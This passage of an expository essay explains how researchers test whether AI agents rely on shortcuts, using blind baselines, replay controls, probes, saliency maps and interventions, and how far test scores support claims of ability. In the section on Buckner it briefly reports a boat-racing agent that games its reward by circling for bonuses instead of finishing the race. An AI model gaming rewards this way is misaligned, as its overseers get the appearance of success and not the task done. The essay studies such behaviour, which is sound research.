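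*Revisiting EmbodiedQA* (2019) replied that a blindfolded method navigates no better than chance and the other agents navigate much better, which makes their answers more credible. Scoring movement and answers separately is sensible, but good navigation doesn't show that an agent used what it saw to answer, because it can walk to the right object and then give the answer it would have guessed from the question.

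### Navigation without sight

Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018), in *Shifting the Baseline*, extended the method to navigation. They trained and tested each published model with one kind of input replaced by zeros. The network kept its size and structure, so a weaker architecture could not explain the results. In one task, agents followed written directions through photographs of real houses. The table shows how often they reached the target in houses not seen in training. Every version except the scripted walk also received its own previous action and a signal showing which moves were possible.

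| Input | Trained along correct routes | Trained on its own moves |
|---|---|---|
| Vision and language | 19.6% | 21.8% |
| Language, no vision | 22.1% | 13.9% |
| Vision, no language | 16.6% | 13.3% |
| Neither | 17.1% | 3.2% |
| Simple scripted walk | 16.3% | 16.3% |

In the first column, the agent without sight did better than the full model. During that training, a program moved every agent along the correct route regardless of the action it predicted. Those routes had strong regularities, such as rarely turning left immediately after turning right, which an agent could learn without seeing anything.

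When agents chose their own moves during training, the order reversed, and the full model led by about eight points. Thomason and colleagues suggest that the wider exploration and longer training helped the model connect the directions with the views. A blind baseline's result therefore depends on the training method as well as the questions, so researchers have to rerun the baseline when that method changes.

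Careful benchmark design can remove much of the bias. Another benchmark used randomised scenes so that the question alone revealed little about the answer. There, the language-only model scored 41.7%, the same as always choosing the most common answer, while a model that also received a map of every object scored 88.3%. On embodied question answering, the scores were 48.8% for language alone, 19.8% for the most common answer and 64.0% for the full model with a perfect route.

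The blind agent's score in these comparisons shows how well an agent can do on the test without vision. It doesn't show whether a sighted agent ignores what it sees, because the blind agent is a separate network trained without visual input. To find out whether a particular sighted agent uses its observations, an experimenter has to remove or replace them after training, as the audit of image-cropping models did with random crops.

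### Blind tests as part of building a benchmark

Benchmark designers can also run the blind test before they publish. *E3VS-Bench* (Sakamoto, Miyanishi and colleagues, 2026) asks questions about realistic three-dimensional scenes. The agent can move a camera in any direction, turn it and tilt it, for example to read the label on an egg carton.

They had GPT-5.1 attempt each question twice, once with no image and once with only the starting view. A judge model scored each answer from 1 to 5, and they discarded any question that scored 3 or more on either attempt. The finished benchmark has 2,014 episodes in 99 scenes.

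Their evaluation also includes a graded series of baselines: no image, the starting view, a view from above, and a view that people had marked as sufficient to answer the question. Another baseline lets a model search within the starting image without moving the camera. The difference in performance between the starting view and the sufficient view estimates how much an agent could gain by moving well. If an agent does badly even with the sufficient view, it has trouble reading the scene, and better exploration would not be enough.

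The filter removes only what GPT-5.1 could answer on those attempts. A model with different knowledge may still guess some of the remaining answers, so each new model needs its own blind score. The filter also makes GPT-5.1's blind score artificially low, which could distort comparisons with other models.

### When two conditions diverge after the first step

A counterfactual pair for a picture classifier consists of two pictures that differ only in the cue. For an agent that moves, the observations in the two runs may differ in other ways too. If the cue changes the agent's first action, its next observation also differs, and after a few steps the two runs may have little in common.

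A made-up example shows the problem. A lamp near the entrance of a room makes an agent turn left in 70% of runs, against 30% when the lamp is absent. From the left, the agent can read a sign well and answers correctly 90% of the time. From the right it manages 50%. Its overall accuracy is then

with the lamp: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 78%

without the lamp: 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 62%

The lamp raises accuracy by 16 points because it affects what the agent chooses to observe. The agent never uses the lamp to choose an answer, but an experimenter who saw only the answers might conclude that the agent had learned to connect the lamp with the right answer.

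To separate the two, the experimenter can record the agent's views in runs with and without the lamp, then edit the lamp into or out of each recording. The experimenter then plays each edited recording back to the agent and asks for an answer.

| Source of the views | Lamp edited out | Lamp edited in |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without the lamp | 62% | 62% |
| Runs with the lamp | 78% | 78% |

Only the rows differ here, so the whole effect comes from where the agent looked. If the lamp influenced the answer directly, the columns would differ.

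A simpler approach is to measure only the first decision after the change, before the runs diverge. Gerigk and colleagues did this for one of their measures of shortcut use in robots, calculating it from the first observation of each run and keeping the model's random noise the same. This gives a clean comparison but misses any cue the agent uses later.

To study the cue's effect at a later point in the task, an experimenter can run a simulated agent up to that point, save the complete state of the simulator and the agent's memory, and continue from two copies that differ only in the cue. Repeating this from many points and with different random numbers gives an average effect for each stage of the task. Researchers can't copy a live animal such as a bee, but they can decide at random, just before each choice, whether the cue appears.

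A drawback of fixed inputs is that the results can differ from what the agent does when it acts. The CoinRun agent had two parts, an actor that chose its moves and a critic that estimated future reward. Langosco and colleagues gave the critic 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. The coin made no discernible difference to the critic's estimates, but images from the end of the level got much higher values. The estimates were highest just before the wall, yet the wall was permeable and the actor ran straight through it. A researcher with only the critic's estimates would have expected the agent to stop there.

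### Replaying another agent's observations

A replay control gives one agent the observations that another agent chose. *Theory of Space* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used this control to separate gathering evidence from reasoning about it. Models explored three connected rooms containing 12 objects and then answered questions about the layout. In the replay condition, instead of exploring, they answered from a log of observations collected by a simple program.

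| Model and form of the observations | Explored for itself | Received the program's log |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, images | 46.0% | 57.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, images | 57.3% | 60.5% |
| GPT-5.2, text | 72.0% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, text | 81.5% | 86.5% |

Both models did better with the program's log than with their own exploration, so weak reasoning cannot explain all of their errors. GPT-5.2 tended to rush through each newly discovered door and leave rooms half explored. In the text version, its disadvantage when exploring for itself grew from 14.5 points with two rooms to 20.5 with four. The difference was not due to the program's log being longer, because the models still did better with a text log from a program that took only about nine steps.

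The program's log contained different observations from the ones the models collected. The comparison therefore measures the quality of their exploration, but not whether choosing an observation changes how a model uses it. Testing that would require giving one copy of the model's log to a second copy. A related comparison could expose policy confounding, in which an agent relies on correlations created by its own routine. Such an agent should do well with its own log but worse with an equally informative log from an agent with a different routine.

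### Replay during training

Experimenters can also have agents share observations while they learn. In an experiment by Held and Hein (1963), one kitten walked around and its movements carried a second kitten through the same scenes. Only the kitten that walked developed adequate vision. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) adapted this experiment for Atari agents in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. An active agent learned by playing, while a passive agent with the same architecture trained on the same data in the same order.

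The passive agents generally failed to learn games that their partners played well, and different starting weights were not the cause. In a second version, the researchers copied a trained agent, let one copy keep playing without learning, and trained the other on the resulting data. The learning copy quickly got worse in all but the easiest games.

Ostrovski and colleagues trace the failure mainly to actions that the active agent seldom takes. The passive agent overestimates the value of some of these actions and cannot correct its estimates by trying them. It did better when the active agent took more random actions. Sticky actions, which sometimes repeat the previous move, didn't help because they add no new choices to the data. A passive agent's failure is therefore poor evidence of a shortcut, since gaps in the data can cause it without any misleading cue.

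*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) adds to such comparisons a third agent that draws its training data at random from everything the active agent collected. Comparing it with the passive agent that receives the data in the original order shows whether the order matters.

Giving agents identical observations doesn't control for differences in their actions and rewards. Psychologists call two animals yoked when both receive the same outcomes but only one controls them. The psychologist Russell Church objected that the outcomes are timed to the behaviour of the animal in control, so they suit it better than its partner, and that testing more pairs doesn't remove this bias. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) uses two identical copies of a language model to avoid differences between individuals.

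In his first experiment, the two copies in each pair received the same rewards in a two-turn game, but only one copy's rewards depended on its answers. That copy later learned a new task faster in all eight pairs. But the copies had also practised different answers, even though their rewards matched. The copies whose answers determined the rewards gave the rewarded pair of answers in 4,039 of 4,096 rounds, while their partners did so in only 634.

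Schulz therefore wrote the answers in advance for a second experiment. Both copies trained on the same answers in the same order and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards followed a particular pair of answers. That copy again learned the new task faster. His experiments concern the speed of later learning, but the same method could test how shortcuts form. Two copies of an agent could train on identical observations and actions, with a cue that predicts the reward for only one copy. A crossed-cue test could then compare their shortcut rates.

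## Detecting shortcuts from gaze records and internal states

An experimenter can also narrow down which rules an agent could be following by recording what it observes or examining its internal states. This helps the experimenter choose which change to the test is worth trying.

### What a record of sensing can prove

Suppose a robot must sort parcels into a domestic bin and a foreign bin by reading the address label, but in training every domestic parcel also had a blue stripe and every foreign one a red stripe. If the robot's camera never pointed at the label during a trial, the robot cannot have used the label on that trial. If it still chooses the correct bin on nearly all such trials, it must be using other information.

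This argument holds only if the record is complete. People notice things at the edge of their vision, which a record of gaze direction misses, and ordinary video was too slow to capture the honeybees tasting feeders in flight. A program can log every input to a simulated robot or a language-model agent, but the agent may still remember the answer from earlier trials or from training.

If the robot did look at the label, the gaze record doesn't show whether it used the label. Honeybees that failed the above/below task inspected the lower shape about as often as bees that learned the task, and some image-cropping models did as well with random crops as with the crops they chose.

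### From a log to a test

The experimenter first divides the scene into regions, here the label, the stripe and the plain cardboard. The experimenter should set the boundaries before looking at the agent's choices, because it is easy to redraw them afterward until a pattern appears. If people code the regions from video, two coders who don't know the outcomes can code the same clips and compare results.

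The log lists each inspection with its region, start time and end time. The order of inspections can be informative. For example, a robot that stops looking as soon as it has seen the stripe probably needs no more information. Duration is harder to interpret, since a long look may only mean the print was small.

Next, the experimenter uses part of the log to find a rule that predicts the robot's choices, and tests the rule on the remaining trials. Accurate predictions don't establish a cause, because an agent may look longer at something it has already decided to choose. The experimenter therefore finally covers the region that seems to matter. The table shows invented results for the parcel robot, which would be right half the time if it guessed.

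| Condition | Correct bin |
|---|---|
| Nothing covered, robot looked at the label (60% of trials) | 93% |
| Nothing covered, robot never looked at the label (40%) | 92% |
| Label covered | 91% |
| Plain cardboard covered | 92% |
| Stripe covered | 55% |

The second row alone proves that the robot doesn't need the label. The third suggests that the robot gained little from the label even when it looked at it, and the last identifies the stripe as the cue. Covering the cardboard tests whether a patch on the parcel disturbs the robot regardless of what it covers.

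If the robot could use either the label or the stripe, covering one at a time would not hurt its performance, so the experimenter should also cover both. The experimenter should keep recording gaze throughout, because an agent that controls its camera may search elsewhere when a region is covered.

### Information that memory adds to the sensors

A sensing record contains nothing about what the agent retains after it looks away. Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, proposed a measure of this. With E for the state of the world, M for the agent's internal state and S for the current sensor readings, it is

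R = I(E; M | S) = H(E | S) − H(E | S, M)

H is entropy, or uncertainty in bits. R is how much knowing the agent's memory reduces uncertainty about the world for someone who already knows the agent's sensor readings. Conditioning on S excludes devices like a camera, whose stored picture matches the scene but contains only what the sensor has just supplied.

For example, suppose a block is small or large with equal probability. Half the time the sensors identify its size, and half the time their reading fits both sizes equally well. The agent's memory of the size is right 90% of the time in either case. Then

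H(E | S) = ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5 bits

H(E | S, M) = ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.47 = 0.23 bits

R is about 0.27 bits. The ordinary mutual information between memory and block size is about twice that, 0.53 bits, because it also includes trials in which the sensor readings already determined the block size.

The measure can miss what an agent with a fixed habit remembers. On the agent's usual paths through the T-Maze, its location already reveals the colour. If location counts as a sensor reading, H(colour | location) is zero on those paths, and so is R for the colour, whether or not the agent still remembers the signal. An experimenter would have to push the agent off its path and then measure R to find out whether it remembers.

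### Evolved agents with a blind spot

Marstaller and colleagues tested the measure on a variant of Beer's task with falling objects. A block two or four units wide falls diagonally through a 20 × 20 grid, and an agent on the bottom row has to catch the small blocks and avoid the large ones. The agent's four sensors have a gap in the middle, so only three of the eight possible readings identify the block's size. The agent therefore has to compare readings from at least two moments.

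An evolutionary algorithm developed two kinds of controller, neural networks and "Markov brains", over 10,000 generations, with 200 runs of each. A Markov brain is a network of logic gates whose nodes are either on or off. In 18 runs, the Markov brain made the right decision from all 80 starting conditions, while the best neural networks did so from 77.

Average R rose over the generations in both Markov brains and neural networks. At the end of the runs, Markov brains with a higher R tended to perform better (rank correlation 0.55), but the neural networks showed no such relationship (−0.10). Both held more information about the state of the world two steps earlier than about its present state, which fits a task where the agent needs two readings to work out the direction of motion.

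Part of the difference between the two kinds may come from the measurement. To calculate R for the neural networks, Marstaller and colleagues reduced each continuous internal value to 0 or 1. They argue that this introduces no bias, but their proof applies to very fine divisions, whereas dividing the values into two groups can only lose information.

An experimenter can calculate R separately for each feature of the world, and so could compare what an agent remembers about the task with what it remembers about a cue. But a high R doesn't show that the agent acts on the information. A more direct check, which Marstaller and colleagues also describe, is to force a node on or off and see whether performance changes.

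### A language model in grid worlds

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined behavioural tests with an analysis of internal states. The agent, OpenAI's open reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B, had to reach a goal square on a grid one move at a time. It received the whole grid as text at every step, so it did not choose its observations.

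Arghal and colleagues had first tried hiding cells until the agent came near them. GPT-OSS-20B retraced its steps needlessly, ran into walls and headed for known dead ends. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a stronger model, made the same mistakes, except that it did not run into walls. The researchers left this version out because they could not tell whether the mistakes came from a lack of ability or from not pursuing the goal.

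With the full view, the model's moves became less accurate as the grids got larger and had more walls. Rotating, reflecting or transposing a grid, or swapping its start and goal, made no significant difference, so the model was probably not relying on a preferred direction or layout.

Arghal and colleagues then added keys to some grids:

| Grid | Reached the goal | Picked up the key |
|---|---|---|
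| Key needed to open a door | 100% | 100% |
| Useless key, no door | 98.9% | 17% |
| Two equally short paths, useless key on one | 71.4% | 67.3% |
| The same two paths, no key | 75.5% | – |

When the key was useless, 75% of the model's mistaken moves took it closer to the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games. The prompt for these grids also explained how keys open doors, which may have contributed. In the test with two paths, the model took the path with the key in 67.3% of runs. They do not report how often it took the same path when there was no key, so the model may have preferred that side anyway.

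### Maps decoded from the model

A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict some fact from a network's internal activity. Arghal and colleagues trained one to predict whether each cell of the grid held the agent, the goal, a wall or open space, using activity from just before the model began its written reasoning. It classified about 70% of cells correctly. Its best guesses for the agent and the goal were on average less than two steps from their true positions, but it located walls poorly. After the reasoning, accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, while the model's next move became easier to decode.

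Arghal and colleagues then calculated the best moves on each decoded map. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were among them. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded map. They conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than from a lack of goal-directedness.

The same data give reason for caution. The model's moves fitted the real grid more often (86.9%) than they fitted the decoded maps. Combining the reported percentages gives a rough breakdown of all moves on the smallest and largest grids:

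| The move was among the best on | 7 × 7 grids | 15 × 15 grids |
|---|---|---|
| Both the real grid and the decoded map | 89% | 66% |
| Only the real grid | 9% | 13% |
| Only the decoded map | 1% | 13% |
| Neither | 1% | 9% |

If the model acted on the decoded map, its moves should follow that map when it disagrees with the real grid. On small grids the moves followed the real grid far more often, so most of the errors in those maps probably came from the probe. On the largest grids the moves followed each about equally often. Some mistaken moves will also fit an inaccurate map by chance, because in a grid with few walls, two of the four possible moves are often tied for best. Scoring the moves against maps decoded from unrelated grids would show how often this happens.

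When Arghal and colleagues also allowed for several possible positions of the agent and the goal, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the real grid did. But each extra position can make more moves count as correct, so this comparison needs the same kind of control.

### Saliency maps

Saliency maps resemble gaze records but are derived from the network itself. One common method blurs one small region of the image at a time and measures how much the network's output changes. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 claims about game-playing agents that relied on saliency maps, only three of which came with further experimental evidence.

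Atrey and colleagues tested three hypotheses of their own by changing the state of a game and watching how the saliency maps responded. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and researchers have often described agents as aiming for a tunnel through the wall of bricks. The saliency map highlighted a tunnel, but when Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, the highlight grew stronger or weaker depending on where the tunnel was. They would not have expected this from an agent that had learned to recognise tunnels.

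In Amidar, a maze game with enemies, the saliency map often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's character. Freezing the score, counting it down or replacing it with random numbers lowered the agent's reward by different amounts, mostly because the agent died sooner, but the highlight on the score hardly changed. Much as with the timer in the Sonic games, the map correctly identified something the agent depended on, but it didn't show how the agent used the score or how much a change to it would lower the reward.

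The third hypothesis came from watching the maps, where nearby enemies looked more salient to observers. But over 1,000 frames, distance and salience had no consistent relationship, and moving the enemies had almost no effect.

These tests used one type of agent in two games, so they do not show how often saliency maps are misleading, but they do support treating a map as a source of hypotheses. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes most later uses of saliency maps with game-playing agents as exploratory, and proposes measuring how an agent's attention changes over training.

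### Information that a network holds but does not use

Probes have a similar limitation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a probe may detect something that merely accompanies the target property, and that later layers may never use what the probe finds.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches in both directions between what can be decoded from a network's internal values and what affects its answer. Their network counts black shapes in an image. It keeps a list of numbers for each patch of the image and collects the answer in a separate summary list. They used activation patching, which copies internal values from a run on one image into a run on another and checks whether the answer changes.

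In the last layers, a probe could read the total count with more than 90% accuracy from a patch containing a shape, but copying that patch's values did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, probes on these patches were much less accurate, but copying a patch's values from an image with two shapes into an image with one changed the answer from one to two. Choosing a layer by probe accuracy would therefore have missed the layers where these values affected the answer.

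In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in the language model Gemma-2-9B. They split the model's internal activity into thousands of features and removed selected groups. Removing features that ranked highly both for the probe and for influence on the model's answers changed up to 27% of its true-or-false answers. Removing an equal number that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%.

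On statements not used in the selection, the first two figures were 12.2% and 8.5%, a smaller gap than in the headline result. Some gap was also likely because the researchers had chosen the first group partly for its influence on the answer.

### What intervening on internal states adds

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) intervened on an agent that had learned a shortcut. Langosco and colleagues had trained it to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. An observer who saw it go to the corner could not tell whether it had registered the cheese.

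Mini and colleagues found 11 groups of internal values, called channels, that tracked the cheese's position. They replaced these values with ones from another maze and checked whether the agent's most likely move changed at a point where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The same-place case serves as a control, because inserting values from another maze can disturb a network whatever those values represent.

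Changing one of 32,768 values in the network could often send the agent to a chosen part of the maze. Moving the real cheese worked better, which suggests that other parts of the network also track the cheese. The agent therefore had usable information about where the cheese was, but its habit of going to the corner often outweighed that information.

A failed intervention is harder to interpret. Arghal and colleagues copied GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity from one grid to another that called for a different move. Copying one layer at a time never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, even at the places where they had decoded the maps. Copying all layers at once did change it, but only at the text of the grid or just before the answer. Copying at the grid text is close to giving the model a different grid, and copying just before the answer is close to copying the answer itself. Arghal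 and colleagues acknowledge that it remains open whether the model uses the decoded maps.

Information may be spread over several layers or directions, so changing one of them can have no effect even if the network uses the information. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) recommends trying a wider set of directions when an intervention fails at the layer where a probe works best. The result also depends on how researchers fit the probe. In *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), ordinary linear probes decoded their target but failed when experimenters intervened along the directions the probes had found. Probes mostly passed this test when their settings had been chosen for success under intervention.

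Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, combined these checks on an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They trained probes on the agent's internal states to predict where it would later push each box, and used the same kind of probe on the raw board as a control. The control did far worse, so the first probes were not just solving the puzzle themselves. The team then steered the agent by altering the decoded plans inside its network.

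For the parcel robot, an experimenter could let it inspect a label and then replace its memory of the address with one from a run with a different address, without changing the camera image or the stripe. If the robot then switched bins, but didn't when the replacement came from a parcel with the same address, it was using the label. If it never switched, the replacement might have missed some of the places where the network stores the address. Trying the same replacement on a robot trained without stripes, which has to rely on the label, would show whether the method works.

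## What passing a narrow test says about general competence

An engineer who suspects that the parcel robot is following stripes can cover them or replace the robot's memory of the address. Most people who rely on a test can't do either. They see that an agent passed, conclude that it has an ability, and expect it to succeed at other tasks that need the same ability. Both inferences require assumptions that the score alone can't justify.

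### From a score to an ability to a prediction

Suppose the parcel robot sorts 92% of parcels correctly. That shows it can read addresses only if a robot that couldn't read them would probably have scored lower. But such a robot could have scored just as well by using the stripes. To expect the robot to do well in another depot, we must also assume that the work there depends on reading addresses and that nothing there, such as dim light, stops the robot from reading them.

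The first assumption concerns what psychologists call construct validity, the degree to which a test score reflects the ability the tester wants to measure. A construct is something that can't be observed directly, such as motivation or navigational skill, so researchers have to infer it from behaviour. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, highlights two related kinds of validity. Predictive validity is how well a measure forecasts later results, and external validity is how well a conclusion holds for other subjects or in other situations. For example, a written intelligence test may work well for people, but a dog would score zero because it can't read.

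Burden also distinguishes between measuring performance and measuring capability. An agent that solves every maze up to 10 × 10 squares and no larger ones would score 80% on a test in which four fifths of the mazes are that small, and 20% on a test in which one fifth are. Its size limit is the same on both tests, so the limit predicts how it will do on a new set of mazes better than either percentage does.

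But the limit is useful only if size is what makes mazes hard for this agent. An agent that always keeps its left hand on the wall can solve very large mazes if all the walls connect, yet it can fail a small one whose goal stands beside a detached wall. Someone who measured only the largest maze it solved would greatly overestimate its ability to solve mazes.

### How much a pass should change the estimate

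Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that an agent has the ability, and that agents with the ability pass the test 90% of the time. Let p be the chance that an agent without the ability passes by a shortcut. By Bayes' rule,

P(ability | pass) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × p)

| | Shortcut passes 80% of the time | Shortcut passes 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of ability before the test | 0.20 | 0.20 |
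| After a pass | 0.22 | 0.69 |
| After a failure | 0.11 | 0.03 |

Both tests are equally hard for a capable agent. They differ only in how often an incapable agent passes, and we can't infer that rate from a high score.

Repeating the weaker test may not help. If each pass were independent evidence, ten in a row would raise the probability that an agent is capable from 0.2 to about 0.45. But a shortcut is usually a stable rule. Suppose that 80% of incapable agents have a shortcut that works every time, while capable agents fail one test in ten. Ten straight passes then lower the probability to about 0.10, because capable agents are less likely than incapable ones to pass all ten. One pass on the weaker test followed by one on the stronger test raises the probability from 0.2 to about 0.72, if the two results are independent.

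The result also depends on the starting estimate. If that is 0.5 instead of 0.2, passing the weaker test raises it to 0.53 and passing the stronger one raises it to 0.90. Much of the argument about animal and machine minds is in effect about which starting estimate to use.

### Morgan's canon and Buckner's objection

In the 1890s, the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule, now known as Morgan's canon, that researchers should not credit an animal with a higher mental faculty if a lower one can explain what it did. By this rule, Hans's correct answers were no reason to credit him with arithmetic once head movements could explain them. Likewise, researchers should not credit the honeybees that passed the above/below task with a spatial concept while "look for a cross at the bottom" explains their choices.

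The canon protects against reading human thoughts into animals, but it is a limited guide to the truth, because an agent may not have used a shortcut that could explain its result. In the probability example, following the canon means starting with a low estimate, but the canon doesn't specify how low. It can also become harder to apply as evidence accumulates. Suppose an agent passes five quite different tests, and an incapable agent has an independent 50% chance of finding a shortcut for each. Each shortcut may be "lower" than a general ability, but the agent is less likely to have found all five than to have the ability. Even from a starting estimate of 0.2, the probability that it has the ability rises to about 0.83.

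In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2021) objects that sceptics hold animals and machines to standards that people don't meet. He calls this bias "anthropofabulation", or scoring nonhuman performance against an inflated picture of human competence. In some comparisons, researchers tested children on a caregiver's lap and chimpanzees with strangers behind Plexiglas. The sceptics overlooked the difference because they assumed human performance didn't depend on such support.

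Buckner finds the same bias in criticisms of neural networks, such as the claim that they need far more examples than people do. He replies that ten minutes with a new toy may give an infant tens of thousands of examples rather than one. He cites a rate of ten to twelve images per second for human vision, which gives only 6,000 to 7,200 views in ten minutes. His total therefore depends on the brain replaying those views later, which he says happens during sleep and daydreaming.

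Another criticism is that agents trained on rewards exploit the reward instead of solving the problem. A well-known agent in a boat-racing game kept circling to collect bonuses and never finished the race. Buckner points out that human players of *Fallout 4* spent twelve hours building and dismantling statues of a baseball player because each one gave them a few points. People blame the game's designers for this rather than concluding that the players misunderstood the game, and Buckner thinks we should judge the boat-racing agent the same way.

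He is right that the same standard should apply to both. If a person could pass a test by the same shortcut, the person's score is equally weak evidence, but that doesn't make the machine's score any stronger. The *Fallout* players could presumably also finish the game in the ordinary way if they had an incentive to, whereas the CoinRun agent ran past the coin even when the coin was the only thing that earned a reward. A new test can distinguish an agent that chooses an exploit from one that has learned nothing else.

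Buckner also sets aside the claim that networks' strategies transfer poorly to radically different tasks, calling it an open empirical matter. Shortcuts show up as failures of transfer, so we can't tell from his rebuttals whether a particular agent uses one.

His objection is stronger against critics who raise the standard after each success. He warns that critics can redefine "real" or "genuine" learning whenever a machine passes a test. Sceptics can avoid this by stating in advance which result would change their minds, and defenders of the machine can likewise state which failures would change theirs.

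### When a failed test misleads

A failure can be as hard to interpret as a pass. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when prompted to use that knowledge. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" by mistake still knows the past tense of "swim".

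Infants know that unsupported objects fall, though their ordinary behaviour doesn't show it. They drop their toys without seeming to expect a fall, but they also have poor control of their hands. When psychologists showed them objects that either rested on a surface or floated in the air, the infants stared longer at the floating ones. This test could detect their knowledge because it didn't require skilled hands.

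Removing an obstacle can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, possibly because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which makes it more likely that he lacked the ability itself.

The probability example shows how much an unrelated obstacle can weaken the evidence from a failure. Suppose the test also requires something else that capable agents find difficult, so they pass only 30% of the time, while incapable agents pass 10% of the time. A failure then lowers the probability that an agent is capable from 0.20 to only 0.16. If capable agents passed 90% of the time, the same failure would lower it to 0.03.

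Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons fairer: give machines people's constraints, give people machines' constraints, and adapt the task to each. Buckner describes an experiment of the second kind, by Zhou and Firestone. Image classifiers confidently label some pictures that look meaningless to people. The classifiers had to choose from a fixed list, whereas people can normally say that a picture shows nothing. When people also had to choose from a list, they could often predict the classifiers' labels. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision* re-analyzed those data with a different statistical approach and still found above-chance agreement.

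The distinction can also be used to excuse any failure, because anyone can propose another obstacle. Such an explanation is worth taking seriously if it correctly predicts that the agent will succeed once the obstacle is removed, as the infants did and Nim did not. For agents that choose their own observations, the obstacle may be their choice of where to look. If a robot never turns its camera towards a label, the test can't show whether the robot could read it, so the tester should also give the robot a clear view of the label.

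### Tests written for people

Developers often report how language models do on exams meant for students. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) ask what would justify interpreting these results the way we interpret students' results. They argue that a short exam can test people's understanding because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions will expose the mistake.

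They make this precise by treating an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels every possible example or definition as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is f*. A keystone set S is a minimal set of questions that only a person with the correct interpretation can answer correctly throughout:

if f is a human interpretation and f = f* on S, then f = f* everywhere

A model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers every question in S correctly but has the wrong interpretation. The name comes from the story of Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

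Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that a test designed for people is valid for a model only if the model's misunderstandings resemble human ones. Validity requires only a slightly weaker condition, that every wrong interpretation a model might have leads to at least one wrong answer in S. For example, a model could misunderstand haikus in a way no person ever has and still fail the exam. Exam writers have spent years learning how students go wrong, but they have no such knowledge of models. In the probability example, they may have lowered p to 0.1 for students while it remains at 0.8 for a model.

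To see whether this happens in practice, the researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The table shows how often they made mistakes when using a concept they had defined correctly.

| Task | Reported "potemkin rate" | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | about 28% |
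| Produce an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example so that it fits or doesn't fit | 0.40 | 40% |

The researchers scaled the first rate so that guessing between two answers would score 1, which makes it about twice the share of errors. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

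These results show that a good definition was poor evidence that the models could use the concept. They are weaker evidence that the models' errors were unlike human ones. Mancoridis and colleagues assume that people who can define a concept can also use it, and they support this with examples of mistakes they think no such person would make, rather than with scores from people on the same tasks. Some of the questions were about psychological biases in Reddit posts, and a person who could define a bias perfectly might also get these wrong. Buckner's warning applies here because the study compares measured machine performance with assumed human performance.

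The researchers considered whether giving a single definition was too easy a test of understanding. They simulated longer exams that also required correct answers to several classification questions, and found only modest improvement. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model then answered ten more questions correctly. A model with an independent 95% chance of answering each question correctly would meet that standard only about 60% of the time.

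They also measured inconsistency in two ways. In the first, a model produced an example of a concept and later judged whether its own example was correct. In the second, it wrote and answered new questions related to one it had got right, then graded its answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 were the most inconsistent of the nine models on the first measure but among the three least inconsistent on the second. If both procedures measured the same lack of understanding, their rankings should agree more closely. A disagreement between a model's answer and its grade shows that one of them is wrong, but the error might be an occasional slip, such as writing "swimmed" for "swam", rather than a lasting misconception.

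The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates don't describe current systems. But the argument about tests doesn't depend on those rates. Anyone who uses a human exam to draw conclusions about a newer model still needs some evidence of how that model fails.

### GPT-6 Astra and the two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar, turn-based games without instructions. A player can work out the rules and the goal only by exploring, and then has to reach the goal, so the games test sensing policies as well as reasoning. The ARC Prize Foundation designed them to measure the remaining gap between AI and general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human.

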